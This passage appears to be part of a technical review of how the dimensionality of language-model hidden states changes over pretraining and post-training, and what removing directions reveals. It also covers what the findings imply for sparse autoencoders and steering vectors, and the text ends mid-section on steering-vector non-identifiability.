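In the first phase, the effective rank collapses quickly while the learning rate is still increasing. Li and colleagues give an example from OLMo-2-7B at this stage. After 1,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens, the model continued the opening of a story with loops such as "The sky was a dark, dark, dark". After 3,895 billion tokens, it wrote mostly coherent paragraphs. This does not show that low dimension causes repetition, because a model trained on so little text has many other shortcomings.

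In the second phase, the effective rank grows two- to threefold. To find out what the Pythia models were learning, Li and colleagues compared their probabilities for answers to trivia questions with those of an ∞-gram model. It is a lookup table that finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. The run was at most four tokens long in 72 percent of cases, so agreement with the table mainly reflects knowledge of short phrases. Agreement increased during the second phase and peaked near its end.

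In the third phase, the effective rank falls again and α rises. Agreement with the lookup table levels off or drops slightly, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of trivia questions, climbs steeply. Li and colleagues conclude that the model is now learning to combine information over longer stretches of text. The climb could also come from learning rarer facts, since trivia questions are usually short and depend heavily on stored knowledge. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved during both the expansion and the compression.

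The sequence can continue past three phases, as it did in OLMo-2-7B, which went through further expansion and compression later in training. Each pretrained model comes from a single training run, so the results do not show how much the timing would vary if the model were trained again.

### A small model of the cause

Li and colleagues propose that the phases result from three ordinary features of language-model training: some tokens are much more common than others, the loss is cross-entropy, and the width is far smaller than the vocabulary. They tested this in a linear model with no attention. Each input has a hidden state h and a correct class c, which stands for the next token. As in a language model, class j has the logit wⱼ · h and the softmax probability pⱼ. One step of training with step size η changes the hidden state by

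Δh = η(w_c − Σ pⱼwⱼ).

This moves h towards the vector of the correct class and away from the probability-weighted average of all the class vectors. The correct class's vector also moves towards h, while the others move away as described earlier.

At the start of training, the model assigns every token about the same probability, so the most common tokens contribute most to the total update and the model learns them first.

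The next step concerns the singular values of the matrix of hidden states. If the hidden states and class vectors start out suitably balanced, they stay balanced and share the same directions. Each singular value σᵢ then changes at the rate

dσᵢ/dt = ηgᵢσᵢ,

where gᵢ measures how well the remaining errors line up with direction i. Li and colleagues infer that new information tends to go into directions that are already strong.

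This formula alone does not explain compression. If two singular values of 2 and 1 both grow by half, to 3 and 1.5, the gap between them widens, but their shares of the total and therefore the effective rank stay the same. Compression also requires a larger gᵢ for the stronger direction, which the theorem does not guarantee.

In the simulation, the vectors for common classes first separate and line up with the hidden states. The whole cloud of vectors then expands as the model becomes more confident about those classes, which raises the effective rank. Rare classes separate last. Because there are fewer dimensions than classes, the model has to reuse existing directions for them. After about 200 steps, the largest singular value grows faster than the second, and the effective rank then falls.

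Li and colleagues also changed the three conditions in turn:

| Change to the small model | Effective rank after the initial phase |
|---|---|
| None | Rises, then falls |
| All classes equally common | Keeps rising |
| Three dimensions for four classes | Keeps rising |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | Rises and quickly levels off |

Three dimensions are enough for four classes because adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities. These causal tests show that compression in the small model depends on all three conditions, but not that transformers compress for the same reason. The small model is linear and its inputs are mutually perpendicular, so learning one example does not directly alter the hidden state of another. A direct test would be to train transformers on text with more even token frequencies, or with a vocabulary smaller than the width, and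 check whether the compression disappears.

### Results from other training runs

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, found a similar sequence with a different measure. They calculated the participation ratio of the tokens within each document at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, excluding the first few tokens and any unusually long hidden states. The ratio dropped sharply early in training, recovered, and fell again late in the run. Massive activations also appear early in Pythia's training, but because of these exclusions they cannot explain the whole pattern.

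The hidden states changed abruptly between steps 256 and 512, or roughly 0.5 to 1.1 billion tokens. Song and colleagues plotted the participation ratio against a measure of how far apart different documents' hidden states are. Between those steps, the states in the later layers moved almost entirely into the region of the plot that finished models occupy. In eight finished models with widths of 1,536 to 5,120, the typical participation ratio in the later layers was 117. Pythia-1.4B ended training at 27, but it was measured on shorter texts, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

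Song and colleagues also measured 156 untrained networks. Those with small random weights mostly had a low participation ratio in the deeper layers, while those with large weights mostly had a high one. The size of an early collapse may therefore depend on the initial weights as well as on what the model learns. The collapse is not specific to text, since the effective rank of a randomly initialised model also collapsed when it was trained on time series, according to *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026).

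The newest open checkpoints show no clear compression. In *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) measured effective rank as a fraction at the last token of multiple-choice exam questions, using seven checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and eleven of Apertus 1.0 8B. In OLMo 3, the fraction for the residual stream rose slightly, from 0.700 to 0.716, while accuracy on knowledge questions rose from 28 to 59 percent. In Apertus, fractions stayed near 0.64 to 0.67 between 210 billion and 15 trillion training tokens, while accuracy on knowledge questions rose from 26 to 62 percent.

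This is weak evidence against a compression phase, mainly because the samples are small. Each set of questions had 160 prompts in each of two categories, so the effective rank within a category could not exceed 159. The fractions therefore cannot be shares of the models' full width, which is 4,096. Under the rule from Chun and colleagues given earlier, true participation ratios of 2,000 and 1,000 would be measured as 148 and 138 with 160 samples. Effective rank is a different measure, but a sample of this size would also hide much of a large fall in it. The first Apertus checkpoint also comes long after other models collapse and begin to recover.

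*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports new training runs with the same overall pattern of expansion and compression that Li and colleagues describe, though the timing and size of these changes differed between layers. Some of the models trained on formal logical derivations before ordinary language. In the middle and later stages of language training, these models had a much lower effective rank and a steeper spectrum than models without the logic training. Early training data can therefore affect a model's effective dimension much later in training.

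*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports expansion and compression in larger OLMo-2 models, but measures information instead of dimension. The models first gained information about the output and then discarded information about the input. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first stage but did not come close to the theoretical optimum in the second. This kind of compression need not lower the effective rank. For example, rounding every entry of a hidden state discards information but can leave the spectrum almost unchanged.

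### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Li and colleagues tracked the effective rank through the three stages of this post-training for Tülu 3.1, AI2's version of Llama-3.1-8B.

1. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses. The effective rank rose steadily.
2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows the model pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The effective rank rose again.
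3. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets the model attempt tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems, and reinforces successful attempts. The effective rank fell steadily.

Li and colleagues suggest that DPO expands the spectrum because its loss has the same form as the loss in contrastive learning, where a network learns to tell a matching example from a non-matching one. Contrastive training raises the effective rank of image models. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the loss.

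To study robustness, they fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on Anthropic-HH, a set of about 161,000 conversations. With longer pretraining, the fine-tuned model predicted held-out conversations from the same set better, but its loss on a different set, AlpacaFarm, levelled off or rose slightly. They also fine-tuned each checkpoint separately on AlpacaFarm and had another language model compare the two versions' answers. The Anthropic-HH version's win rate fell from 14 to 9 percent as pretraining lengthened.

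Li and colleagues conclude that models with more pretraining, which here also had a higher effective rank, are more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. But the experiment varied the length of pretraining, which changes many other properties of the model, so it does not test whether the expansion during fine-tuning itself reduces robustness. The comparison also favoured the AlpacaFarm version, whose training data resembled the test questions, so the falling win rate could mean that this version improved faster.

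The fall in effective rank during reinforcement learning came with less varied problem-solving. Li and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers to each problem from a mathematics competition and estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of N sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from N. A problem with one correct answer in 512 has a pass@16 of 3 percent but a pass@256 of 50 percent, so large values of k reward rare successes. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did better than its DPO starting point at 16 attempts and worse at 256. It had become more reliable on some problems while losing occasional solutions to others.

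The link between this loss of variety and the effective rank is only a correlation. Li and colleagues measured the spectrum on web text and the variety of solutions on maths problems, and both changed over the same training stage. The order of the stages is another difficulty, because reinforcement learning began only after two stages had expanded the spectrum. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examines 13 OLMo 3 checkpoints, six of which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Measuring the effective rank of those six would show whether compression also occurs without an earlier expansion.

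In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for small groups of feed-forward neurons associated with repetition or with excessive agreement with the user, and found a low-dimensional subspace for each behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning moved these subspaces substantially, while reward-based training largely kept them and changed how the model used them. DPO often kept them too, so on this measure it resembles reinforcement learning more than supervised fine-tuning. This grouping of training methods differs from the earlier one, but the two sets of results are compatible because a subspace for one behaviour can stay in place while variance elsewhere spreads out or contracts.

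### Whether dimension drives behaviour

SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank across checkpoints, with coefficients between −0.64 and −0.89 in five Pythia models and −0.62 in OLMo-2-1B. The reported p-values are very small, but they were computed as if checkpoints from one run were independent observations. Two quantities that both drift over training tend to correlate even if neither affects the other.

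The sign of the correlation also depends on which part of training is included. SciQ accuracy and effective rank both rose during the expansion phase. In the fine-tuning experiment, OLMo-2-1B had a higher effective rank after more pretraining, which does not fit a simple rule that better models are more compressed. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

The formal-logic experiment tests whether early training data affects the spectrum, but it cannot isolate the spectrum's effect on skill, because the logic training could have improved the models in other ways. Oskin's penalties, described earlier, come closer to isolating that effect because they change the geometry of models trained on the same text. Most of those models performed about equally well despite large differences in participation ratio. A more specific test would hold the effective rank steady during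 the compression phase and measure whether accuracy on trivia questions still rises.

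## What happens when directions are removed

Researchers test whether a trained model needs a direction by deleting it and measuring how much the predictions change, because a spectrum cannot show this. Deleting an unused direction should change nothing. In recent models, deleting even the tenth of directions that appear least important makes predictions noticeably worse, and directions that appear unused on one kind of text can matter on another.

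### Projection at one layer

Wang and colleagues ranked the directions at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B by singular value. They replaced every hidden state with its projection onto the top n directions, ran the remaining layers as usual, and measured the loss, Lₙ. They report the fraction of the loss recovered,

(L_zero − Lₙ) / (L_zero − L_full),

where L_full is the loss of the intact model and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace the whole vector. To recover 99 percent, they had to keep 96.9 percent of the residual stream's directions, or about 3,970 of 4,096. The feed-forward block's output needed 95.3 percent of its directions, and the attention output only 39.1 percent, or about 1,600.

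The zero baseline makes these figures hard to compare. Llama-3.1-8B has no bias terms, so a stream of zeros stays at zero through every later block. All the logits are then zero, so the model gives each of its 128,256 vocabulary tokens the same probability, and its loss is ln(128,256), or 11.8 nats. If the intact model's loss is 2 nats, recovering 99 percent of the gap still leaves a loss of about 2.1 nats and a perplexity about 10 percent higher than the intact model's.

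Zeroing one attention block's output does much less harm, because the rest of the stream remains. Wang and colleagues replaced this output with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the loss rose by only 0.008 nats despite a normalised error of 0.32. One percent of the attention gap is therefore probably tiny. The attention output needs far fewer directions even though the standard is much stricter.

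The model may need fewer than 3,970 directions in the residual stream, despite the high count. Directions are restored in order of variance, so one essential direction near the end of the ranking keeps the count high even if thousands before it are useless. Massive activations could have this effect. Wang and colleagues excluded extremely long hidden states when they computed the directions, so a direction with an enormous activation at the first token but nearly constant values elsewhere could rank very low. Projection would then remove the massive activation until almost every direction had been restored. Restoring the directions in a different order would test this explanation.

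### Deleting directions from every layer

SliceGPT (Ashkboos et al., 2024) permanently deletes directions, producing a narrower model. It relies on the fact that rotating the whole residual stream leaves the predictions unchanged.

To prove this, let N(h) be the hidden state h divided by its root mean square. A rotation Q does not change the length of h, so N(Qh) = QN(h). Each block multiplies N(h) by an input matrix W_in, applies a nonlinear operation, and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_out to produce its update, F(h). Now replace W_in with W_inQᵀ and W_out with QW_out. When the block reads Qh instead of h, the nonlinear operation receives

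W_inQᵀN(Qh) = W_inQᵀQN(h) = W_inN(h).

This is the same input as before, because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The new output matrix then rotates the block's update, and the stream becomes

Qh + QF(h) = Q(h + F(h)).

The stream therefore keeps the same rotation after every block. Rotating the embeddings introduces this rotation, and multiplying the unembedding by Qᵀ cancels it.

The proof does not cover the scales that normalisation learns for each coordinate, because scaling coordinates and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by multiplying the scales into the next input matrix. For LayerNorm models, they also build mean subtraction into the embeddings and output matrices.

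The method then works through the model block by block:

1. Run calibration text through the model and record the normalised hidden states that the block reads. The main experiments used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens.
2. Compute the matrix C, the average of hhᵀ over all tokens, without subtracting the mean. Its eigenvectors are the principal components, and they form the rows of Q, from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.
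3. Build Q into the weights. The last coordinates of the stream now have the smallest average squared values.
4. Delete the last k coordinates by cutting the last k columns from the input matrices and the last k rows from the output matrices.
5. Move on to the next block, using hidden states from the model as modified so far.

Only the fourth step changes the predictions. Because the hidden states are normalised first, a few very long ones cannot dominate C.

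Ashkboos and colleagues found that the principal components differed too much between blocks to use the same rotation for all of them. They therefore inserted a matrix into the residual path between blocks to undo one rotation and apply the next. These matrices add parameters, so deleting 30 percent of the width of Llama-2 70B removes only about a quarter of its parameters.

The rotation is essential. When Ashkboos and colleagues skipped it and deleted the original columns with the smallest norms, perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few deletions.

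### What the deletion costs

The table shows the models' perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, without any retraining. Ashkboos and colleagues calibrated the models on the training part of the same collection.

| Directions deleted | OPT 6.7B | OPT 66B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.85 | 9.33 | 5.47 | 3.32 |
| 10% | 10.92 | 9.43 | 5.89 | 3.69 |
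| 20% | 11.48 | 9.57 | 6.64 | 4.25 |
| 30% | 12.51 | 9.85 | 8.12 | 5.05 |

Deleting 30 percent of the directions raised perplexity by 6 percent in OPT 66B and by 52 percent in Llama-2 70B. Ashkboos and colleagues relate this difference between the families to their spectra. Variance is spread more evenly in Llama-2 7B than in OPT 6.7B, so Llama-2 7B has fewer low-variance directions to delete. They also report that larger models tolerate deletion better. This is clear for OPT, but in Llama-2 the relative rise in perplexity was slightly larger at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

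The damage looks smaller on multiple-choice tests. With 25 percent of the directions deleted, OPT 66B kept 99 percent of its average accuracy on five tests, Llama-2 70B kept 96 percent, and Phi-2, which has 2.8 billion parameters, kept 87 percent. For these results, Ashkboos and colleagues calibrated on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that resembles the tests. When they calibrated on WikiText-2 instead, Llama-2 70B kept only 91 percent.

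A later experiment suggests that the choice of calibration text matters even more for perplexity. Thrash and colleagues applied SliceGPT to Llama-2 7B with the same number and length of sequences, but took them from educational web pages. Perplexity on WikiText-2 was 8.16 with 10 percent of the directions deleted, compared with 5.89 in the table, and 14.68 with 20 percent deleted, compared with 6.64. The implementations may differ in other ways, but the text is the most likely cause. So many of the directions that Ashkboos and colleagues could delete with little increase in perplexity were probably unused only on text like the calibration set.

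Variance is also a poor guide to how many directions each layer can lose. Ashkboos and colleagues deleted the same share of variance at every layer, instead of the same number of directions, while keeping the total share of directions deleted near 25 percent. This lowered perplexity slightly in four OPT models but raised it in all three Llama-2 models, from 6.84 to 7.63 in the smallest.

### Combining variance with sensitivity

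SliceGPT deletes the directions that contribute least to the hidden states' squared length. It treats an error of a given size as equally harmful in every direction. Thrash and colleagues also account for the sensitivity matrix H described earlier. They measure output divergence, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the token probabilities of the original and altered models.

Suppose a stream has two directions. The first has an average squared position of 4 and a sensitivity of 0.01. The second has an average squared position of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 1. By the approximation given earlier, the expected divergence from deleting a direction is half the product of the two numbers:

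- First direction: ½ × 4 × 0.01 = 0.02 nats.
- Second direction: ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 nats.

SliceGPT would delete the second direction, because its squared position is an eighth as large. But that does 12.5 times as much damage.

When we delete several directions at once, their effects can add up or cancel out. Let the columns of U be the directions to delete. Thrash and colleagues look for the U that minimises

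Tr(UᵀCU · UᵀHU).

If the output is equally sensitive to every direction, H is a multiple of the identity matrix and the objective is the same as SliceGPT's.

Minimising this expression directly is slow. For a single direction u, there is a shortcut based on the identity

ab = ¼ min (τa + b/τ)²,

where the minimum is over positive values of τ. If a is uᵀCu and b is uᵀHu, the expression in brackets equals uᵀ(τC + H/τ)u. For a given τ, the best u is the eigenvector of τC + H/τ with the smallest eigenvalue. In the example, τ = 1 gives the two directions scores of 4.01 and 1.5, so the method picks the second. At τ = 0.05 the scores are 0.4 and about 20, so it picks the first. Comparing the products for these two candidates, 0.5 and 0.04, shows that the first is the right one to delete.

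Thrash and colleagues delete the k directions given by the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. This minimises an upper bound on the objective. They try five values of τ and keep the candidate with the lowest value of the objective itself. Estimating H for Llama-3.1-8B added 9 minutes to a calibration that takes about an hour.

Deleting 10 percent of the directions in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B gave an output divergence of 0.75 nats with SliceGPT and 0.40 with the new method. This means that tokens drawn from the original model's predictions kept, on average (geometric mean), 47 percent of their original probability with SliceGPT and 67 percent with the new method. The next table shows the effect on accuracy. GSM8K is a test of school-level maths problems, and the other columns show averages over seven multiple-choice tests.

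| Directions deleted | Seven tests, by variance | Seven tests, with sensitivity | GSM8K, by variance | GSM8K, with sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 68.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| 10% | 65.8% | 66.3% | 80.3% | 81.4% |
| 20% | 61.1% | 62.1% | 74.0% | 75.1% |
| 25% | 58.0% | 59.0% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| 30% | 54.0% | 55.7% | 52.8% | 55.1% |

Choosing more carefully which directions to remove reduces the performance loss, but most of it remains. When 10 percent of directions are removed, the new method reduces the drop in GSM8K score by about one point, but the score still falls by four points.

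The advantage in divergence also depends on the model and the calibration text. With text from RedPajama, a broader web collection, the new method reduced divergence from 0.55 to 0.45 in the same Llama model. In Mistral 7B, it reduced divergence from 0.19 to 0.17. Still, the new method had a lower divergence in every comparison across five instruction-tuned models and three base models. Salfati found that average sensitivity is nearly uniform in GPT-2. These results are evidence that this is not true of the larger models, because both methods would choose the same directions if sensitivity were uniform.

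Average accuracy can hide large gains and losses on individual tests. Deleting 10 percent of Phi-3 Medium's directions, chosen by variance, lowered its average accuracy only from 73.0 to 72.8 percent. But accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 76.1 to 71.8 percent, while accuracy on an easy science test rose from 81.4 to 86.0 percent.

Better optimisation is unlikely to find many more idle directions. Thrash and colleagues ran another 10,000 optimisation steps for each set of deleted directions, and the divergence with 10 percent of directions deleted stayed at 0.40. However, the objective is approximate because it averages sensitivity over tokens and leaves out how errors at different tokens and layers combine. A better objective might yield a less harmful set.

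### Disturbing the low-variance remainder

Guda tested low-variance directions by disturbing them instead of deleting them. The experiments targeted the remainder from the four-part split described earlier, which spans more than 99 percent of the stream's dimensions.

In one experiment on ten instruction-tuned models, Guda altered the remainder once, about an eighth of the way through the network. Shuffling its coordinates and randomly flipping their signs, which preserves its length, gave an average output divergence of 2.85 nats. Halving its length without changing its direction gave only 0.047 nats. Randomly rotating the hidden state's component in the leading subspace, which has only about four dimensions, gave 0.052 nats.

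Guda concludes that the remainder's direction matters much more than its size. Comparing shuffling with halving exaggerates the difference, because shuffling changes the remainder more. The shuffled remainder is nearly perpendicular to the original, so the squared distance between them is about twice the original squared length. For halving, the squared distance is only a quarter of the original squared length, an eighth as much. The remainder also appears to include the average hidden state over all prompts, so it probably makes up most of the hidden state. If so, halving the remainder nearly halves the whole hidden state, which the next block's normalisation would largely undo.

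Including the average also makes the shuffling result harder to interpret, because the damage could come from losing a constant that later blocks rely on rather than information about a particular prompt.

Most of the altered models still wrote coherent text. When Guda shuffled the remainder once at the start of a response, 6 percent of the responses stayed identical to the original and 2.5 percent broke down. Most of the rest differed from the original but were coherent.

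Guda also rotated smaller sets of directions about 70 percent of the way through the network, at every step of generation, using 80 story openings.

| Directions rotated | Number | Matching tokens before the first change | Outputs that broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading subspace | 12 | 1.2 | 6% |
| Second subspace | 16 | 5.6 | 4% |
| Highest-variance part of the remainder | 33–51 | 6.5 | 9% |
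| Random directions | 12 | – | 2% |
| Part of the remainder that changes most between tokens | 64 (10 in Mistral 7B) | – | 92% |

Rotating the highest-variance part of the remainder had about the same effect as rotating the second subspace. But the part of the remainder that was rotated had nearly three times as many directions on average, so each direction probably mattered less.

The last row is the clearest evidence that directions with low variance in one sample can be essential. The original subspaces reflect only differences between prompts at the final token, and the directions in the last row vary little there but a lot from one generated token to the next. They would probably not have counted as low-variance in a larger sample that covered every position in each text, so the result does not show that directions with low variance across all text are essential.

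In another test, Guda replaced the remainder at each step with its value from the previous step. In all ten models, every response diverged from the original within its first two tokens. This is unsurprising, because the swap gave the model the previous token's values in over 99 percent of its dimensions. None of these experiments deleted the remainder or isolated single directions within it, so they do not show how many of its thousands of directions a model needs.

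### Deletion followed by retraining

Engineers who want a smaller model can delete directions from an existing one and then retrain it. If the retrained model performs well, the smaller width is enough for the task, but the original model may still have used the deleted directions.

Suppose a model stores two rarely active features along perpendicular directions. Deleting either direction erases a feature, so the model was using both directions. After retraining, the model could store both features along the remaining direction with opposite signs, as in the earlier superposition example. It would then recover almost all its performance with one dimension, although it originally used two.

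Llama-2 shows the same distinction in real models. The 13-billion-parameter version has a width of 5,120, so deleting 20 percent of its directions leaves 4,096, the width of the 7-billion-parameter version. Ashkboos and colleagues measured a perplexity of 5.81 for the reduced model without retraining. The smaller model, trained by Meta at that width from the start, had a better perplexity of 5.47 despite having fewer layers. The larger model was therefore using at least some of the deleted directions, but a model trained without them can predict the test text better than the reduced model did.

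Ashkboos and colleagues also tested a small amount of retraining, which they call recovery fine-tuning. They used LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices, on about 5,000 sequences from Alpaca. The table shows average accuracy on the five multiple-choice tests with 25 percent of the directions deleted.

| Model | Intact | After deletion | After deletion and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
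| Llama-2 7B | 69.0% | 60.9% | 63.0% |
| Llama-2 13B | 71.8% | 65.4% | 68.2% |
| Llama-2 70B | 76.6% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| Phi-2 | 72.2% | 62.5% | 65.2% |

Llama-2 70B kept 96 percent of its original accuracy before fine-tuning, and only this figure is evidence about idle directions. The paper's abstract gives the 99 percent reached after fine-tuning.

The gain is hard to interpret even as a measure of recovery, because Ashkboos and colleagues did not give the intact models the same fine-tuning. After deletion and fine-tuning, Llama-2 70B scored 58.7 percent on a hard science test, compared with 57.3 percent for the intact model, so part of the improvement may come from learning the style of the tests. When they calibrated and fine-tuned Phi-2 on WikiText-2 instead, its average rose only from 54.5 to 55.2 percent, and they found no fine-tuning settings that improved the OPT models.

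Longer retraining might recover more performance, but it could also move more information into the remaining directions. The result would be even weaker evidence about which directions the original model had left unused.

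## What the findings mean for sparse autoencoders, steering vectors and lenses

Deletion experiments test what a model needs, but interpretability researchers more often want to know what a hidden state contains. The tools they use to find out can give misleading results when the spectrum is uneven.

### Dead entries in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each entry j has a direction dⱼ of length one, which researchers hope matches one feature that the model uses. For a hidden state x, the encoder scores every entry, keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder then adds up the chosen directions:

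z = TopK(Wx + b), then x̂ = Σ zⱼdⱼ + c.

Training a sparse autoencoder minimises the squared distance between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂. Wang and colleagues call a dictionary entry dead if it never becomes active over 10 million tokens. Dead entries take up memory and computation without helping to reconstruct the activation.

The table shows the share of dead entries in SAEs that they trained on Llama-3.1-8B, each with 32,768 entries.

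| Vectors | Effective rank | 32 active entries | 64 active entries | 128 active entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 7 | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Attention output, layer 15 | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| Attention output, layer 23 | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Residual stream, layer 7 | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
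| Residual stream, layer 23 | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs have lower effective ranks, and sparse autoencoders trained on them have far more dead entries. Competition between entries could explain the link. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has about 19 percent of its squared length in any given 768-dimensional subspace. If the attention outputs lie mostly in such a subspace, an entry that training has fully aligned with it scores about 2.3 times as high as one still pointing in its random initial direction. Only the k highest-scoring entries receive updates, so entries that improve early keep being selected, and the rest may never become active.

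Wang and colleagues removed this disadvantage by starting every dictionary entry inside the active subspace. They computed the top 768 singular directions of the attention outputs, projected the random starting dictionary onto them, and set the encoder to match. With 32,768 entries, 50 active at a time, the average number of dead entries fell from 16,144 to 4. Starting in a random subspace made the results worse.

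With a million entries, cutting the dead share from 87 percent to below 1 percent required a different optimiser, SparseAdam, as well as the new starting point. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps applying a running average of past gradients to an entry while it is inactive, whereas SparseAdam updates an entry only when it is active. At this size, the new starting point alone left more dead entries than an older remedy that adds a training term for inactive entries, but the new starting point gave more accurate reconstructions of the attention outputs.

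Reviving dead entries improved accuracy only slightly. In the smaller dictionary, reviving about 16,000 entries lowered the reconstruction error by 5 percent. Human raters who did not know which SAE an entry came from found a clear pattern in 31 of 50 entries with the new method and 30 of 50 without it.

Low dimension cannot be the only cause of dead entries. The residual stream has nearly the same effective rank at layers 15 and 23, but with 32 active entries, the share of dead entries was 46 percent at one layer and 0.3 percent at the other. The new starting point also made little difference on the residual stream at layer 15. Wang and colleagues consider the causal mechanism unresolved.

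In their experiments, almost none of the SAE's live dictionary entries, with or without the new method, pointed towards the subspace in which attention outputs hardly vary, but this does not show that the subspace is empty. It may contain no separate features, or its signal may be too small for the SAE to learn. Squared error gives low-variance directions almost no weight, so an SAE can fail to represent them even if the model's predictions depend on them.

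### Why PC1 has no unique sparse decomposition

Squared error has the opposite effect on a direction with very high variance. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, where massive activations often put most of the variance along PC1. They repeated the training with different random seeds and checked which entries recurred.

Suppose the SAE has to rebuild a vector av, where v is PC1 and a is a positive number. One entry pointing along v is enough. But take any direction u perpendicular to v, and two entries at 60 degrees to v, one on either side:

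d₊ = 0.5v + 0.87u, and d₋ = 0.5v − 0.87u.

The two entries sum to v, so activating both with strength a also rebuilds av exactly. Almost any direction u works, because the two u components cancel. Another training run could produce a direction u′ perpendicular to u, and its entries would then have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with the first run's. The TopK rule limits only the number of active entries, and two is well within the 64 that Delisle and Tan allow, so the objective doesn't favour one solution over another.

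The same cancellation makes these entries look important. Deleting d₊ leaves an error of 0.87a along u, a direction unrelated to the original vector. With a massive activation, a is so large that the error can be much larger than everything else in the hidden state. In GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, removing only the part of an entry's contribution outside PC1 caused 88 to 100 percent of the average damage from removing the whole contribution.

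Delisle and Tan ranked entries by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero. They counted an entry as recurring if some entry in another run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important entries failed to recur, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. In the two Gemma-2 models, where PC1 holds a smaller share of the variance, around 90 percent of the top 50 recurred.

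To test the explanation, they added a penalty on the sum of activation strengths. In the example, the single aligned entry needs a total strength of a and the pair needs 2a, so the penalty favours alignment. With the penalty, the share of GPT-2's top 50 entries that recurred across runs rose from 6 to 95 percent, with almost no change in reconstruction error or sparsity. This supports the claim that TopK does not determine whether the aligned entry or the pair is learned. But most of the top 50 were still only partly aligned with PC1, and the number of such entries in the dictionary rose from 65 to about 1,300. The penalty made different runs produce similar partly aligned entries, which is not quite what the example predicts.

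### How variance explained hides errors

Researchers usually judge an SAE by the share of variance it explains. Let w be the share of the variance along PC1, and let V be the total variance. The squared error splits into a part along PC1, E₁, and a part outside it, E′. The unexplained fraction overall is

U = (E₁ + E′) / V.

Outside PC1 the variance is only (1 − w)V, so the unexplained fraction there is

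U′ = E′ / ((1 − w)V).

SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, and in these models E₁ was less than 0.3 percent of the total error. If we set it to zero, then

U′ / U = 1 / (1 − w).

When the first principal component (PC1) holds half of the variance, an SAE's true error outside PC1 is twice its reported error. When PC1 holds 99 percent, the true error is 100 times the reported error. Delisle and Tan report a factor of about 890 for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

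The proposed solution is to subtract each hidden state's PC1 component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the models with the problem, this raised the share of top-50 entries that recurred from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. The unexplained share outside PC1 fell by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 33 to 22 percent, and by less than 5 percent in the other models. Before this change, Qwen's SAE used about 63 of its 64 active entries to rebuild PC1 at tokens with massive activations.

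For an existing SAE, leaving entries with some PC1 alignment out of the importance ranking works nearly as well as retraining. The filtered ranking also led to better choices of entries to edit. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a sentence's verb between "is" and "are" by changing five of the top 50 entries. The success rate in Pythia-1.4B rose from 0 to 32 percent with the filtered ranking and to 38 percent with the retrained SAE, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed below 5 percent.

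Even after PC1 was removed, only 44 to 68 percent of all SAE dictionary entries recurred across runs, so the runs still divide up the rest of the hidden state differently. The distortion varies a lot between published SAEs. In the typical SAE from Llama Scope, Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 collection, the error outside PC1 was only 2 to 5 percent higher than the reported error. In Qwen Scope it was typically about 99 times as high, but only about 3 percent higher once Delisle and Tan excluded extremely long hidden states.

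### Whether steering vectors are unique

A steering vector v is a direction that researchers add to a hidden state to change a model's behaviour, for example to make its answers more formal. To find one, they usually run the model on pairs of contrasting prompts and average the differences between the hidden states. Even if adding v makes the output more formal, this does not by itself show that v is the model's direction for formality.

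Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this conclusion does not follow, because infinitely many other vectors would have the same effect. For a small steering strength α,

logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv,

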